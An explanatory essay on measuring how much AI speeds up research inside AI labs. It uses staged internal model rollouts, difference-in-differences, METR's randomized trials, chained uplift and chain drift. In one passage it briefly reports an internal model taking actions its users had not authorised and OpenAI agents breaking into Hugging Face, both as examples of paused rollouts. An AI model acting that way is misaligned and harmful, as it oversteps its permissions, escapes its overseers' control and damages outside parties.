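# Staggered internal rollout of new AI models as a way to measure research speed

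## Staged access and the experiment it resembles

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use them in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI could take over part of each. The size of the resulting speedup matters to governments, which have to decide what to make developers report, and to developers, which need to know whether human review still keeps pace with what the models produce.

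Staged access, which means giving a new model to some teams in a company before others, may offer a way to measure the speed-up. AI developers often do this for other reasons. For a few days or weeks, teams in the same company work with different models, and an analyst can compare what they get done.

The quantity to measure is uplift, the factor by which access to AI multiplies what a researcher or team gets done in a given time. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that it doubles output. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a team with AI would have done in the same week without it.

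Companies publish many numbers that lack this comparison. *Research acceleration* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of how its models drive research inside the lab. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of work by agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for each human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists measures closer to the work itself, such as the share of engineering tasks in a company's own codebase that a model can solve, and the computing power used for experiments designed by models compared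 with those designed by humans. But a researcher may run more experiments simply because they have become easier to run, and learn little from the extra ones.

An OpenAI chart shows that the median researcher's daily AI spending stayed at around $150 into July 2026 and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that the climb began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the chart shows when the rollout began, but it isn't enough to measure the model's effect because it doesn't show what those researchers would have achieved in August with the older model.

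### The subtraction

The direct way to get the missing comparison is full withholding, an experiment that randomly assigns some researchers or tasks to have no AI at all. Because the assignment is random, the two groups don't differ systematically in any other way, so a difference in output larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI.

Staged access does not assign people at random unless somebody adds a lottery. Without one, the analyst is running a quasi-experiment, a comparison in which something other than a lottery run by the investigator decides who gets the treatment. The analyst then has to argue that the groups are comparable or correct for their differences.

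The usual correction is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the teams that gained access and subtracts the change over the same period in teams that had not. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a company gives a new model to its early teams on 1 March, while its late teams keep the previous model until April. The outcome is the number of experiments that an average team completes each month.

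| | February | March |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early teams (new model from 1 March) | 20 | 26 |
| Late teams (previous model in both months) | 16 | 18 |

Looking only at the early teams, one would credit the new model with 6 extra experiments. But the late teams also improved, by 2, without it. Perhaps more computing power arrived in March. Looking only at March, one would credit the model with 8, although the early teams were already 4 ahead in February. Difference-in-differences removes both errors:

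(26 − 20) − (18 − 16) = 4

By this estimate, the early teams would have completed 22 experiments in March with the old model. They completed 26, so the new model multiplied their output by 26/22, or about 1.18.

The 22 is an inference that assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new model, early and late teams would have changed by the same amount. The two groups may start at different levels, as they do here, because the subtraction cancels any fixed gap, but it doesn't cancel a difference in trend. If the early teams were just finishing a slow piece of groundwork and would have reached 24 in March anyway, the model added 2 experiments rather than the 4 shown in the table. No amount of March data can settle which is true, because the early teams had the new model that month.

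*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a model that people lost and then regained. A US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a benchmark of programming tasks. The paper compares 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, measuring the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

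The parallel trends assumption here is that, without the suspension, the merge rate of the Fable 5 users would have changed as the other group's did. The small estimate needs careful interpretation, because developers in both groups were already getting more than 90% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. Everyone in the study also had a strong model throughout. Hua states that this study compares two models, whereas earlier experiments compared having AI with not having it.

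### Experiments that take the AI away

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run two full-withholding experiments with software developers. Much of the interest in a substitute comes from those experiments.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes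 that reviewers requested. It was important to settle the task list before the coin flip because people can use AI to break one job into several, which raises the count of finished tasks.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

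The trial's estimate of AI's effect is now out of date. It covers tools from February to June 2025, used by people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing it to other settings or later models. The gap it found between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it does is still relevant, and is the main reason a company cannot just ask its researchers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and put the gain in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, which may be because they had the earlier trial in mind.

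METR began its second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February (METR, 2026). METR again randomized each task separately. The experiment included 57 developers, 10 from the original study and 47 new, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

The signs in the results are easy to misread. Becker and colleagues define the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

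so a negative number means that tasks took less time. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" therefore describes developers who were faster with AI. The last column below converts each estimate into a multiple of working speed, 1 ÷ (1 + S), which is the form that the definition of uplift calls for.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First study, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
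| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second study include zero. The interval for the returning developers ranges from working somewhat slower with AI to working about 1.6 times as fast. METR did not want readers to take either interval at face value, because some people and tasks were missing from the data.

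More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on ten of them and makes no difference on the other ten, so it cuts the total from 200 hours to 150, a saving of 25%. If the developer excludes five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining 15 take 150 hours without AI and 125 with it, a saving of 17%. This estimate is too low even if randomisation works perfectly, because randomisation can only balance the tasks included in the experiment.

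Other problems came after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble telling how long each task had taken. METR thought its estimate was likely a lower bound on the true speed-up, and called the data very weak evidence about the size of the change since early 2025. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain part of the developers' reluctance, but it judged from its interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI were the larger cause.

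METR is considering several remedies, including higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. Another is to randomise by developer, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from picking tasks to suit the rules, but it would make the refusals worse and require more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

Fully withholding AI would probably be an even greater burden inside an AI company. METR notes in its survey report that such trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort, and in a frontier lab that effort would take up the company's most valuable research time. Staff would also mind losing the tools. The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for one month, though answers varied wildly and METR treats the figure as weak evidence.

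Taking AI away from researchers would also not restore their earlier working conditions if their company has reorganized around AI. Fortune reported that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours, where researchers used to bring their technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. A researcher who gave up AI for a month at such a company would also lack human help that was once available. The experiment would therefore measure the loss from removing AI from a lab built around it, which could be a good deal larger than the gain from introducing it.

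Researchers also have to decide which tools to allow in the no-AI condition. Becker and colleagues banned autocomplete that runs on a language model from the no-AI tasks but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running human uplift studies (experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do), and choosing a control group came up as a central problem. As AI spreads through ordinary software, it becomes harder to define a realistic group without it, let alone recruit one.

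### Why a delay looks easier than a ban

Staged access seems to avoid most of these problems. Teams that get the new model later keep using the previous one, so nobody loses a tool they already have. They don't have to let their tasks be randomly assigned or agree to work without AI for a month. The comparison covers the researchers whose speed one wants to measure, doing the work the company wants done. The study requires little extra work from the company beyond keeping records, since the delay happens whether or not anyone studies it.

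One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this argument for phased rollouts in general, saying that "you can't give [the new technology] to everybody all at once anyways". The expert thought companies that worked with academics could, with little extra effort, get experimental variation from a phased rollout they were going to do regardless.

OpenAI has withdrawn and restored internal access to its models in stages. IT Brief described a limited, monitored internal rollout of a model built to work on problems for long periods. OpenAI halted access after the model took actions its users had not authorised, then rebuilt parts of its monitoring and redeployed the model on a restricted basis. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet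 access. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others had to wait for further changes.

An analyst with the right records could compute a difference-in-differences from those gaps in timing, but it is less clear whether the result would mean anything. OpenAI chose which workloads to restore first based on which could run safely, and those may well differ from the rest in how much a model helps. This matters because Paskov and colleagues say a phased rollout approximates an experiment when its timing depends on operational constraints, such as limited infrastructure or the order of regions, and not on the characteristics of the people receiving the technology. They credit phased rollouts with easing two problems in particular, recruitment and the interpretation of results across models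 and over time. They do not list the choice of a control group, though they describe their matching of problems to remedies as illustrative.

The case for replacing full withholding with staged access depends partly on whether early and late teams are comparable. METR chose at random which tasks could be done with AI, so a task's suitability for AI could not affect the choice. But a manager choosing the first teams for a new model very likely has an opinion about whose work suits it, and may choose them for that reason.

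Comparing a new model with an old one isn't enough to measure how much AI speeds up research relative to no AI. In the invented table, the incremental uplift is 1.18, meaning the new model multiplied output by 1.18 relative to its predecessor. The table doesn't determine the total uplift, relative to no AI. If the early teams would have completed 20 experiments in March without any AI, the total uplift is 1.3. If they would have completed 11, it is nearly 2.4, but the four numbers in the table would be the same. To distinguish these cases, a company needs evidence from outside the table, either from a small group that works without AI or from comparisons of earlier models going back to before the lab had any.

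## What a comparison with the previous model measures

Number a lab's models in the order it adopted them. Let Y₀ be a team's output with no AI, Y₁ its output with the first model, and so on up to Yₙ for the newest. Then

total uplift: Tₙ = Yₙ ÷ Y₀

incremental uplift: Iₙ = Yₙ ÷ Yₙ₋₁

and it follows that Tₙ = Iₙ × Tₙ₋₁. Staged access can supply Iₙ. To turn that into Tₙ, the lab also needs the total uplift of the previous model, which is the original problem again, one model earlier.

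The invented figures below hold incremental uplift at 1.5 and vary how much the previous model helped.

| Effect of the previous model | Output with no AI | Output with previous model | Output with newest model | Incremental uplift | Total uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large gain | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Small gain | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Slowdown | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 1.26 |

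A flawless study of staged access, with teams in random order and no noise at all, would return 1.5 in every row.

The calculation does work in the other direction, because dividing the total gain from AI at one date by the total at an earlier date gives the gain between them. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and at 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Those medians imply a gain of about 1.54 times over the first year and 1.25 times over the second. If people exaggerate both totals in the same proportion, the exaggeration cancels in the ratio, so the 1.54 could be more accurate than either total. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, and the gain over a year includes the effects of new tools and practice as well as new models.

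### When incremental uplift is a lower bound

If the previous model did not slow people down, then Tₙ₋₁ is at least 1 and total uplift is at least as large as incremental uplift. A lab that finds an incremental uplift of 1.5 could then report that AI multiplies its output by 1.5 or more, without taking away anyone's AI tools.

The condition can fail even when people are free to ignore a tool that doesn't help them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had that freedom and still worked at only 0.84 of their unaided speed. The last row of the table uses this figure. There, the newest model multiplies output by only 1.26 relative to no AI, so 1.5 is no longer a lower bound. Such a slowdown is less likely with the models that labs now use as their "previous" model, but the lab has to argue this, because its staged comparison contains no evidence about it.

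Even where the condition holds, the bound applies to the true incremental uplift, not the estimate. A lab whose estimate is 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9, should claim a lower bound of 1.2. The bound also applies only to the outcome the study measured. If a new model makes teams run 1.5 times as many experiments, that result doesn't set a lower bound on the value of what they learn.

A lower bound can be true but too low to be useful. If a minor update has an incremental uplift of 1.02, we learn only that total uplift is at least 1.02, which almost nobody doubted.

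### Multiplying the links

Chaining tries to recover the total by going back through the lab's history. Suppose the first model multiplied output by 1.5 relative to no AI, the second by 1.2 relative to the first, and the third by 1.5 relative to the second:

1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.7

This reproduces the first row of the table, where the previous model had a total uplift of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The algebra is exact, because the middle terms cancel:

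(Y₁ ÷ Y₀) × (Y₂ ÷ Y₁) × (Y₃ ÷ Y₂) = Y₃ ÷ Y₀

Real links come with errors, and the errors multiply too. It is easiest to follow them in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log standard error of 0.10 means that an estimate is typically off by about 10%, and the 95% interval for one such link runs from the estimate divided by 1.22 to the estimate times 1.22. This is a realistic precision: the intervals from METR's two experiments correspond to log standard errors of roughly 0.06 to 0.14. For five links with independent errors, the variances add:

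standard error of the chain = 0.10 × √5 ≈ 0.224

95% factor = e^(1.96 × 0.224) ≈ 1.55

If five links multiply to 2.7, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.2, which means AI could have less than doubled output or more than quadrupled it.

Larger studies would shrink that interval but would not remove a bias that every link shares. If each comparison overstates the gain by 5%, five of them overstate the total by a factor of 1.05⁵, or about 28%, and the 2.7 becomes nearly 3.5. Shared biases are likely because the same company runs every comparison in much the same way. Managers may give each new model first to the teams it suits best, or the company may count the same easily inflated output each time.

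A shared bias also grows faster than random error as the chain gets longer. Over twenty links, the random error grows to a factor of about 2.4, and the 5% bias to about 2.7. This matters for a lab that releases internal models every few weeks and is tempted to treat each one as a link.

### Chain drift

Statisticians who measure inflation have been chaining for over a century, and they know that it can give a wrong result even when the data contain no errors. Ehemann's *Chain Drift in Leading Superlative Indexes* defines chain drift as the difference between the change calculated by chaining over several periods and the change calculated from the two endpoints alone.

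*Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) gives an example with two products. The first goes on sale in period 2, so shoppers stock up and then buy very little of it in period 3. By period 4, prices and quantities are back to their period 1 levels.

| Period | Price of product 1 | Price of product 2 | Quantity of product 1 | Quantity of product 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
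| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

A Laspeyres index takes the basket that people bought in the earlier period and divides its cost at the later prices by its cost at the earlier ones. From period 1 to period 2 that is 105 ÷ 110, or 0.9545. From period 2 to period 3 the basket contains 5,000 units of the first product, so the index is 5,100 ÷ 2,600, or 1.9615. Nothing changes in price from period 3 to period 4. The chain is therefore

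0.9545 × 1.9615 × 1 = 1.872

which amounts to 87% inflation, although every price is exactly what it was at the start. The price cut counted for little because people had been buying 10 units, and the return to the normal price counted for a lot because they had just bought 5,000. The quantities look absurd, but Diewert based them on Dutch data in which a detergent at about half price sold roughly a thousand times its usual volume. More sophisticated formulas that average the two baskets still drift here, by 2% or 3%.

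The same mathematics applies to uplift if we treat the time a task takes as its price. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) does this and distinguishes two ratios. Uplift on old tasks is the time people's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time those tasks take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI. Under certain conditions, the gain in the value of what people produce lies between the two.

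METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time per pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now produce four documents and eight pull requests a day.

uplift on old tasks = (4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 1.33

uplift on new tasks = (4 + 8) ÷ (4 + 4) = 1.5

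If the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Measuring on new tasks overstates this factor by 6%.

In a chain, each link compares a model with the previous model instead of with no AI. Suppose five successive models each halve the time per pull request, and the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly. The value of their work rises by a factor of 5.7. Chaining the uplift on new tasks gives 7.6, which is 34% too high, and chaining the uplift on old tasks gives 4.2. In practice, simply timing the tasks people are doing now can produce a shared bias of about 5% per link.

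Comparing the fifth model directly with no AI would give a much wider range than the chain's 4.2 to 7.6. Pull requests are now 32 times faster than with no AI. On the old tasks the direct comparison gives 1.9, because the documents take up nearly all the remaining time. On the new tasks it gives 16.5, because a day's work with the model would have taken the engineer 132 hours by hand. Diewert notes that, in general, chaining narrows the gap between such bounds when prices and quantities follow smooth trends, but fails when they fluctuate.

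The problem with the detergent sale can also arise in a lab. A team that receives a model good at converting old code may spend a month clearing its backlog of conversions and then do hardly any. If the next comparison uses that month's tasks as its basket, it will give conversions far too much weight. If we read Diewert's prices as hours per task, a chain of uplifts on old tasks ends at 1 ÷ 1.872, or 0.53. This implies that output almost halved, even though every task takes as long as it did at the beginning.

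The bounds on value from old and new tasks also depend on assumptions. Cunningham and Whitfill assume that doubling the amount of every task would double the value, and that people divide their time to produce as much value as they can. METR adds that people must have accurate beliefs about where AI helps. The 2025 trial found that they often don't, and METR warns that such mistakes could reverse the inequalities.

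Cunningham (2025) shows a related problem with a simpler estimate, which multiplies the share of time spent on a task by the speed-up on that task. Time shares from before AI understate the gain when tasks can substitute for one another and overstate it when they complement each other. Time shares from after AI err in the opposite direction. A researcher who has both sets of time shares can work out how readily people substitute one task for another. Staged access can provide both if the lab records how teams spend their time before and after the new model arrives.

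### How large the drift might be

*Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) compared the main methods on household purchases of everyday goods between 2012 and 2019. A monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16% over the period, while an index free of chain drift showed them rising by 2.5%. The chained index used a type of formula that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for one of its own indexes.

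Fox and colleagues also explain why statisticians use chaining despite its drawbacks. By the last month, only 32% of spending went on products that people had also bought in the first month, so comparing the two months directly would have ignored most spending. Where analysts joined indexes from overlapping periods, the entry and exit of products was the strongest predictor of drift. This is a problem for AI research, where tasks come and go quickly. Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of task with agents, choosing ones the AI was good at.

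The extreme case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people do only because AI has made it easy. One of the two economists behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had decided that earlier, weaker tools weren't worth the effort. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. A single link that includes tasks like this can overstate the gain in value by any amount, and the error carries into every later total in the chain.

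High-tech products may be the closest parallel to successive models. *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?* (Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler, 2024) shows that each link in a chained index holds quality constant, but at a different level from the link before. The chain therefore counts some of the improvement in quality as a change in price. For fast-improving goods such as televisions and computers, chained indexes fell faster than a benchmark fitted to all periods at once. For calculators and dot matrix printers, the differences were small and often went the other way. A chain of model comparisons has the same structure, since the first link might cover the work a lab did in 2024 and the last link the very different work it does in 2026. If the bias found for televisions also applies to research tasks, the chain will exaggerate the gain, but retail data can't establish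 whether it does.

Price statisticians avoid drift by comparing periods that are not adjacent. A lab could similarly give a few teams the fifth model and a few the third, then compare the result with the product of the third-to-fourth and fourth-to-fifth results. A large gap would show that the chain was drifting or that one of the studies was wrong. Some people would have to go back two models, which is less of a burden than having no AI, and the lab would have to keep old models running. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed versioned snapshots of models, which would also serve this purpose.

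### Why the middle terms may not cancel

The middle terms cancel only if Y₁ is the same number in both fractions where it appears. But a lab measures Y₁ twice, months apart, first when the model is new and people are still learning to use it, and again when it is the old model that everyone knows well.

Suppose output with the first model is 1.5 times its level without any model at launch, and rises to 1.65 times after a few months of practice. The second model then arrives and raises it to 1.8 times. The lab measures a gain of 1.5 times in its first study and 1.8 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.09 times, in its second. Multiplying the two gives 1.64, but the true total is 1.8, which is 10% higher. The lab missed that 10% because people got better with the first model after the first study and before the second.

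Better tools cause the same problem. If a lab improves its coding agents for everyone between two releases, the output of both early and late teams rises, so difference-in-differences removes the gain and no link includes it. If the improved agent works only with the new model, the link includes the whole gain as part of the model's effect. Either treatment can be reasonable, but a chain that mixes them has no clear meaning. Better tools and greater skill are part of how much AI in general has sped up research, but a chain built only from model comparisons will tend to leave them out.

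Researchers' output without AI can also change over time. Those who have delegated their coding for two years may have forgotten how to do parts of it, and new hires may never have learned. Suppose unaided output was 1.0 before the lab had any AI and would be 0.8 now. If current output is 2.7, AI has multiplied output by 2.7 since the lab adopted it, but losing AI tomorrow would divide output by about 3.4. A chain of comparisons that goes back to before the lab had AI estimates the 2.7, while an experiment that withholds AI today estimates the 3.4. Both estimates can be correct and still differ, so a lab has to decide which quantity it wants before using one to check the other.

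### The missing first link

Most labs could not complete the chain anyway, because they never measured what their first model did relative to no AI. Without I₁, a lab with later links of 1.2 and 1.5 knows only that output is 1.8 times what it was with the first model. The total relative to no AI would be about 1.5 (1.8 × 0.84) if the first model had the same effect as the tools in METR's 2025 trial, but 2.7 if the first model multiplied output by 1.5. Taking the first link from an outside study is risky, since METR's developers were working on mature open-source projects and a lab's researchers are not. The remaining option is to run a small comparison with no AI now, which is easier to include if the order of access is randomised.

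Kwa (2026) tries to estimate the total uplift by comparing a company with its own past. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research involves more than code, so this does not mean 8 times as much research. But Kwa finds that, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, the uplift from coding agents alone is above 2 in every standard economic model he considers. The example of METR's engineer illustrates why the uplift can be smaller than the increase in code. With eight times as many pull requests and no more documents, the value of the engineer's daily work would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

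Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. It depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, which is uncertain because agents can write wordy code and people may take on more Cadillac tasks when code takes little effort to produce. The comparison also has no teams with later access whose change could be subtracted, so the factor of 8 includes the effects of anything else that changed at Anthropic after 2024. Programmers were also already using coding assistants in some of the baseline years. The estimate is still useful as a rough check, because a lab whose chain came to 1.2 while its code output had risen eightfold would need to explain the difference.

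### A higher level and a faster rate

Uplift compares levels of output. If a new model takes a team from 20 experiments a month to 30, the uplift is 1.5, whether the team then stays at 30 or keeps improving. A comparison lasting a few weeks can detect the jump, but it can't show whether output will grow faster afterwards.

A series of jumps produces growth at a rate that depends on both the size of the jumps and the time between them. A 1.5-fold gain every six months multiplies output by 2.25 in a year, while the same gain every four months multiplies it by almost 3.4. Growth speeds up only if the jumps get larger or closer together, so a lab that wants to detect acceleration has to record each model's date as well as its incremental uplift.

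How fast the company's models improve is a separate question, because it also depends on computing power and on how much each extra piece of research contributes. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, because Redwood thinks progress would much more than double if researchers worked about 40 times as fast.

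The two sides disagree about how much uplift speeds up progress. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to uplift raised to some power a, with computing power fixed. If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double the rate, then a is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds progress up by only 30%. If a is 0.5, a fourfold uplift doubles the rate, and a 40-fold uplift multiplies it by more than six. Both sides could therefore agree on how productive the researchers are and still disagree widely about the rate of progress. Neither staged access nor full withholding provides an estimate of a.

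METR therefore describes the productivity of individual researchers as only a proxy for whether AI is speeding up AI progress. One measure Chan and colleagues propose tracks progress more directly. It is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed score on a test. If the requirement halves, efficiency has doubled. But this measure includes improvement from every source, so a company would still have to work out how much of any rise was due to AI.

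### Which decisions need which number

Incremental uplift is enough when the alternative to the new model is the previous one. A lab deciding whether to hold a model back from late teams for another month needs to know how much slower those teams would work with the previous model than with the new one. The same applies to a suspension like that of Fable 5, when most users could fall back on Opus 4.8. If a safety problem forced a lab to switch off every model, it would need to know total uplift, measured against how well its staff can work today without AI.

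Whether a new model is a jump is also a question about increments, and developers already answer it by comparing models, though with capability tests rather than measurements of uplift. In its system card (a published account of a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning requires no estimate of what researchers would do without AI, but it holds only if Mythos 5 is already below the threshold.

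Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5's research capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, which is a relative claim. Separately, it judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". AI-attributable acceleration is measured against having no AI, so a threshold like this depends on the total speedup from AI and on how team speed affects lab speed.

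A company that only compares each new model with the previous one could cross an absolute threshold without noticing. If five successive models are each 10% better than the last, the fifth is 61% better than the model the company started with, yet the company could fairly call each one comparable to its predecessor. To avoid this, it can also compare every new model with the same older model.

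## Which teams get a new model first, and why

Whichever older model a lab uses as the baseline, the comparison depends on the assignment rule. This is the process, written or not, that determines which teams get the new model and when. If the rule favours teams whose output was already rising faster, the new model will appear to speed up research even if it has no effect.

Suppose the early teams' output was growing by 8% a month before the new model arrived and the late teams' by 5%. The late teams get the model two months after the early teams. Both groups start at 100 experiments a month, and the new model is no better than the old one.

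early teams: 100 × 1.08² = 116.64

late teams: 100 × 1.05² = 110.25

false gain: 116.64 ÷ 110.25 ≈ 1.058

The study shows a gain of about 6% even though the model had no effect. The error grows by nearly 3 percentage points for every month the late teams wait, so a six-month gap would produce a false gain of about 18%. The error matters most in studies of small updates, where a model that raised output by 5% would appear to raise it by 11%. If the slower-growing teams had gone first, the same difference in growth would have hidden a real gain of 6%.

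Comparing the teams' output from earlier months can help reveal a difference in trend, though such comparisons have limits. An analyst who knows why each team went first also knows which differences to look for.

### Reconstructing the rule

If nobody wrote the rule down, the analyst has to work it out from records. The table below is an invented example for six teams.

| Team | Access granted | Reason on the approval | First regular use |
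|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 1 March | Helped to build the model | 10 February |
| Safety testing | 1 March | Has to test the model | 1 March |
| Chip software | 8 March | Asked for it; work suits it | 8 March |
| Data cleaning | 8 March | Asked for it | 29 March |
| Model internals | 5 April | Opened to everyone | 20 March |
| Product | 5 April | Opened to everyone | 6 April |

Four teams were approved early and two late, but their actual use of the model didn't always match those dates. The model training team used unfinished versions almost three weeks before its approval, so its February output is not a clean baseline. The data cleaning team didn't use the model regularly until three weeks after its approval. The model internals team was approved late but started using the model in March, perhaps through a colleague's account, so its output that month doesn't show what a team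 does without the model. Only the product team is a clean comparison for all of March.

Access logs should record the version of the model as well as its name, because companies revise models while staff are using them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several changes to the model's training after early versions had gone into internal use. A team that started in March may therefore have used a noticeably different model from one that started in April. The logs should also record which tools each person can use the model in, because someone who has it in a chat window but not in a coding agent has only part of what the early teams have.

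Approval records are most useful if they include the requests that managers refused or put off. A team that asked for the model and had to wait is a better comparison than one that never asked, because it wanted the model, as the early teams did. Managers should record the reason for each grant when they make the decision, because a manager who explains the choice three months later already knows which teams did well.

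Surveys are a weak substitute for these records. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with logs by assuming that someone with no entries didn't use the model. OpenAI cautions that its measures of coding agent use miss some activity because the tools change so fast.

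A jump in use is also a poor way to date access. Willison guessed when Astra arrived from staff spending, which is reasonable for an outsider, but anyone who then used that date to test whether Astra raised spending would be bound to find that it did. Other things also changed in July. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions.

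Companies may already have much of the data an analyst needs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers report which roles can use an internal model, roughly how many people have each type of access, and whether the company logs every interaction. The aim is to guard against employees who might steal or misuse a model. The details could help such an employee, so the guide recommends giving them to regulators in a confidential annex, which an outside researcher would probably not see. Headcounts alone also would not show when each team got access or why.

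After proposing a rule, the analyst checks whether it reproduces the actual rollout order. Suppose the rule "teams with security approval that spend over half their time on code" picks out every early team and no late one. The analyst then knows which differences to correct for, but has no late team with both characteristics to compare with the early ones. If the rule gets a few teams wrong, those teams are the most worth examining, because something else decided when they got the model. It may have been an accident that the study can use or a judgement that nobody recorded.

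### How each reason biases the result

Giving a coding model first to the teams that write the most code can cause two errors. Those teams' speed may already have been changing at a different rate from other teams', which can create a false gain or hide a real one. Even if the trends were the same, the early teams may benefit more from the model than other teams would, so an accurate estimate of their gain would overstate the gain for the whole company.

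Suppose a lab has 20 teams of equal output. A new model raises output by 40% in the 5 teams that mostly write code and by 10% in the other 15. If the 5 coding teams get it first, a perfect comparison finds an incremental uplift of 1.40. The average for the whole lab is

(5 × 1.40 + 15 × 1.10) ÷ 20 = 1.175

Checking for parallel trends can't detect this problem, because the trends are parallel. Researchers can either report the estimate as applying only to coding teams or give some teams of each kind the model early.

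Enthusiasm also tends to push the estimate up. People who ask for every new model are often still getting better at using the old one, so their output would have risen faster even without the new one. They may also put more effort into making the new model work. But those who have learned to work around the old model's faults may gain less when a new model fixes them, which would push the estimate down.

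How much someone used the previous model is a rough measure of their enthusiasm. OpenAI reports that the person at the 90th percentile of its research organisation used more than $7,000 of AI a day, over ten times the median. But OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, so much of the gap could come from differences in people's jobs. An analyst would do better to compare heavy and light users within the same role.

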